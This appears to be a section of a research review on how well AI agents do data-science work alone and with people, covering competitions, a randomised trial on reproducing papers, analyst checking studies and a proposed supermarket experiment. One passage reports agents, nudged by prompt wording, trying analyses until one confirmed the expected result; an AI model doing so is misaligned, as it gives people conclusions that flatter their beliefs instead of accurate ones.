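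Agents can do better with more time. In *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* (Clark), the competition company DrivenData gave two agents 24 hours on some of its past competitions, with no expert guidance. One competition involved scoring audio recordings of children's literacy exercises. The best submission by Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, would have ranked 12th of 37, or 7th when it had nine days instead of one. The agents stopped after a few attempts unless they were told that a particular score was possible.

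Clark also found that both agents passed over better submissions when choosing their final ones, a weakness that a person might be able to correct. Codex fitted its model too closely to the training data and chose a submission that ranked only 19th. Claude Code's final choice ranked 33rd, although an earlier version would have ranked 19th. Some AgentDS teams described avoiding this mistake by choosing models with slightly lower validation scores when they suspected that the higher scores would not hold up on new data.

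Other teams described adding knowledge that was not in the data, such as the normal range for a patient's vital signs. Several had tried fully autonomous agents and gone back to directing the agent themselves. These reports suggest ways that people help, but the teams could not know how the agent would have done with more time, and they chose their own way of working. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the competition was not a controlled experiment on collaboration.

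The artificial data also favoured people somewhat, because the researchers designed it to defeat standard methods. Real companies may have fewer valuable signals hidden in images, or may have signals that nobody has recognised. The models needed no help on some challenges. With one prompt, GPT-5.5 beat 93% of the human submissions on predicting the shelf life of food, but it scored near zero on several others. A team that knew when to trust it could have gained a lot.

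Two of the researchers have a commercial interest in MorphMind, the agent that came first. The paper discloses that Xun Xian and Jie Ding are affiliated with its developer, AIScientists Inc. According to MorphMind's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Ding co-founded the company in 2025, and MorphMind lists Ding as its chief executive. This interest matters for the paper's suggestion that specialised tools can beat general ones such as Claude Code. It doesn't undermine the best team's lead, because favouring MorphMind would have made that lead smaller.

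Another problem with that suggestion is that the compared scores may come from different models. The paper states that all three agents ran Claude Opus 4.7, but an earlier version gave Claude Code the same overall score (0.458) and retail-banking score (0.553) when it ran the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two different models would be very unlikely to match to three decimal places. If the later version reused the old scores, MorphMind's lead of 0.052 could be due to its newer model.

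### A randomised trial on data work

The closest thing to a three-arm experiment on data work is a trial by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, usually of about three people. Each team had seven hours to check a published social-science paper using its original data and code. It had to do three things:

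- Run the code and obtain the published results.
- Look for errors in the code or data.
- Propose and run two robustness checks, which are further analyses that test whether the conclusion holds.

Human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked, and AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves. At each event, two of the papers contained coding errors that the organisers knew about but had not made public. A major error was one that could affect the paper's claims, such as an incorrectly defined variable.

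| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found, average | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found, average | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Of the groups working alone, human-only teams did best on every row, so the gain from combining people and AI is the AI-assisted figure minus theirs. For reproducing results, the gain was −3 points, which could easily be chance. AI-assisted teams found 0.96 fewer major errors per team, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). They found more minor errors, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they were not significantly faster.

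The trial does not establish why the AI-assisted teams missed so many major errors. They may have trusted ChatGPT's reading of the code, or spent time on prompts instead of reading. Much of the difference came from the human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata. Those teams found more major errors than any other group. AI-assisted teams with more experience of AI seemed to find errors faster, but there were too few such teams to be sure.

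The AI-led arm is a poor approximation of an agent working alone. People still had to upload files, write prompts and sometimes run ChatGPT's code on their own computers, and the organisers trusted them not to look at the material. Participants became co-authors of the paper regardless of how well they did, so they had little reason to persist with a frustrating process. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as a lower bound on what AI can do.

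It is also out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and three studies from 2026 suggest that newer systems would do much better:

- Alizadeh, Mosleh and Gilardi (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave Claude Code and Codex 221 tasks based on published studies. Both agents reproduced a large share of the findings, and Claude Code did substantially better than Codex.
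- Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write new analysis code for 48 papers that people had already managed to reproduce. For the three best agents, over 85% of the estimates had the same sign as the original, and over 70% fell within its 95% confidence interval.
- *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compared reanalyses by language models and by people. The models came within a set tolerance in 65% of studies and the people in 66%.

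None of these results measures how well people would do with the newer agents. The human-only teams already reproduced results 94% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. Major errors would be a more informative measure for a new trial, because the AI-assisted teams did worst there and no group was close to perfect.

The third study does suggest that a positive gain is possible. The models' estimates had a correlation of only 0.11 with the people's, so the models and the people may often have been wrong about different studies. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 12% of studies (0.35 × 0.34). Somebody who always knew which one to trust would then be right in the other 88%, but this is a ceiling because in practice people do not know which one is right.

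Working together can also make the person's and the agent's errors less independent. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle changes to a prompt could push agents towards trying different analyses until one confirmed the expected result. If the supermarket's marketing director is convinced that high prices drive customers away, and the data scientist passes this on in her prompt, the agent may produce an analysis that supports this belief. If the analysis is wrong, her review is less likely to catch the mistake, because she expected that answer.

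### How analysts check an agent's work

Whether a reviewer catches an error depends partly on where she looks. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) observed analysts from a large software company as they checked analyses made by AI. The analysts could look at both the data and the procedure. Some relied mainly on the data, for example by reading through the tables, and others mainly on the procedure, such as the code or a description of the steps. Many used one to support the other.

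The study observed behaviour and did not estimate how much either approach improves accuracy, but the two probably catch different errors. In the supermarket project, an analyst who looks at monthly totals might notice that the agent has treated the March till fault as a real fall in shopping, even though the code would look normal. An analyst who reads the code might notice that it counts customers as having left after sixty days instead of ninety, which could easily be missed in the final table. A test with only one of these kinds of error would therefore favour analysts who use the approach that catches it.

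Some developers try to make checking easier. *Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) presents an agent that builds an analysis as a diagram of connected steps, which the analyst can inspect and edit. The agent scored 79% on a preliminary benchmark, compared with 68% for an agent that writes scripts. This is evidence that the diagram helps the agent, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether it helps the analyst. The small PrepBench experiment is more relevant to whether diagrams help analysts, because people in it judged diagrams more accurately than code. Evaluations of collaborative tools should report c, o and checking time, as well as the agent's accuracy.

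### Evidence from other work

The closest large field evidence comes from advertising. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. The participants produced 11,024 advertisements for a think tank. Teams with an agent made 50% more advertisements per worker, and their text was better. People rated the advertisements, which also ran on the social network X, where they were shown about five million times.

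Data science might not benefit in the same way. A think tank can use many versions of an advertisement and drop the ones that fail, but the supermarket needs one correct explanation of why its customers left. Producing 50% more analyses would not help much if somebody had to use the time saved to check them. The trial also compared two kinds of team, so it does not show whether the agent would have done better alone.

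Results from one kind of work may not hold for another. METR's trial with software developers, mentioned earlier, found that AI tools slowed them down. Testini and colleagues call for field studies that compare benchmark results with the effects of people and AI working together. For data science, the most useful study would follow real requests from the first question to the decision somebody bases on the answer.

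### A study for the supermarket

The supermarket could run a three-arm experiment with 40 data analysts, some of its own and some freelancers. It would need 18 tasks that are based on its past projects and take about two hours each by hand. Two senior analysts would agree in advance on the acceptable conclusions, including any alternatives that a good analyst might reach.

| Arm | What happens | Attempts |
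|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Each analyst does three tasks in a day, without AI | 120 |
| Agent alone | The agent does all 18 tasks, 20 times each | 360 |
| Together | Each analyst checks and corrects six of the agent's analyses in a day | 240 |

Half of the analysts would start with the day alone and half with the day of checking, and nobody would see the same task twice. The agent should have at least a full working day for each run, to avoid AgentDS's ten-minute problem. The study would take 80 days of analysts' time, not counting the work of preparing the tasks or the cost of running the agent.

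Of the six analyses that each analyst checks, four would be correct and two would be wrong. Half of the wrong ones would be the agent's own mistakes, taken from its runs alone. The other half would be correct analyses into which the researchers had planted one error, such as these:

- The prediction model uses the column that records cancellation calls.
- The report treats the March till fault as a real fall in shopping.
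- The code links some complaints to the wrong customers.
- The code uses sixty days when the request specified ninety.

The researchers could estimate c from the wrong analyses and o from the correct ones, then put both into the formula with the agent's actual accuracy, which may differ from the share of correct analyses in the test. If analysts catch planted errors much more often than the agent's own mistakes, the planted ones are too obvious, and the researchers should estimate c from the agent's own mistakes only. That estimate could still be too high, because analysts may be more alert in a test than in their usual work.

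Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time, and the analysts fix half of its errors and spoil 5% of its right answers. With 80 wrong and 160 correct analyses, the study would estimate team accuracy at 86%, give or take about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to detect the six-point gain over the agent, though the true margin would be somewhat wider because each analyst checks several analyses. Including more correct analyses than wrong ones helps because, when most of the agent's answers are right, spoiling even a small share of them matters. The estimate for people alone would be less precise, at about 75% give or take 8 points, so the study would need more analysts if people were better than the agent.

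The main measure would be whether senior analysts judge the final conclusion acceptable without knowing which arm it came from. The researchers would also record the analyst's time, including any spent waiting for the agent, and how confident she was in each answer. The marketing director could rate the reports too but, like DSArena's voters, may not notice a statistical mistake. At the end, the researchers would have to tell everyone which analyses were wrong, so that nobody acts on them.

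A fourth arm could have analysts approve each of the agent's steps, which would add another point to the curve of reliability against autonomy. Since there would be no finished analysis to plant errors in at that stage, the researchers could plant faults in the data, such as duplicate cards or another till failure, and count how many reach the final report.

A longer follow-up could test effects that a two-day experiment misses. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not cover longer-term outcomes such as learning and whether people keep their skills. The chain could give a random half of the analysts access to the agent for three months, then have everyone do three new tasks without it. With only 60 attempts in each half, this would detect a fall of about 15 points or more, so it could rule out a serious loss of skill but not a gradual one.

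The chain could also randomly assign its next 200 real requests to an analyst alone or to an analyst with the agent, then compare the share in each group that it has to reopen within three months because of a mistake. With 200 requests, the study would barely detect a drop from 20% for analysts alone to 10% for analysts with the agent. Predictions of which customers will leave are easier to check, provided the chain withholds vouchers from a random group of the customers on the list.
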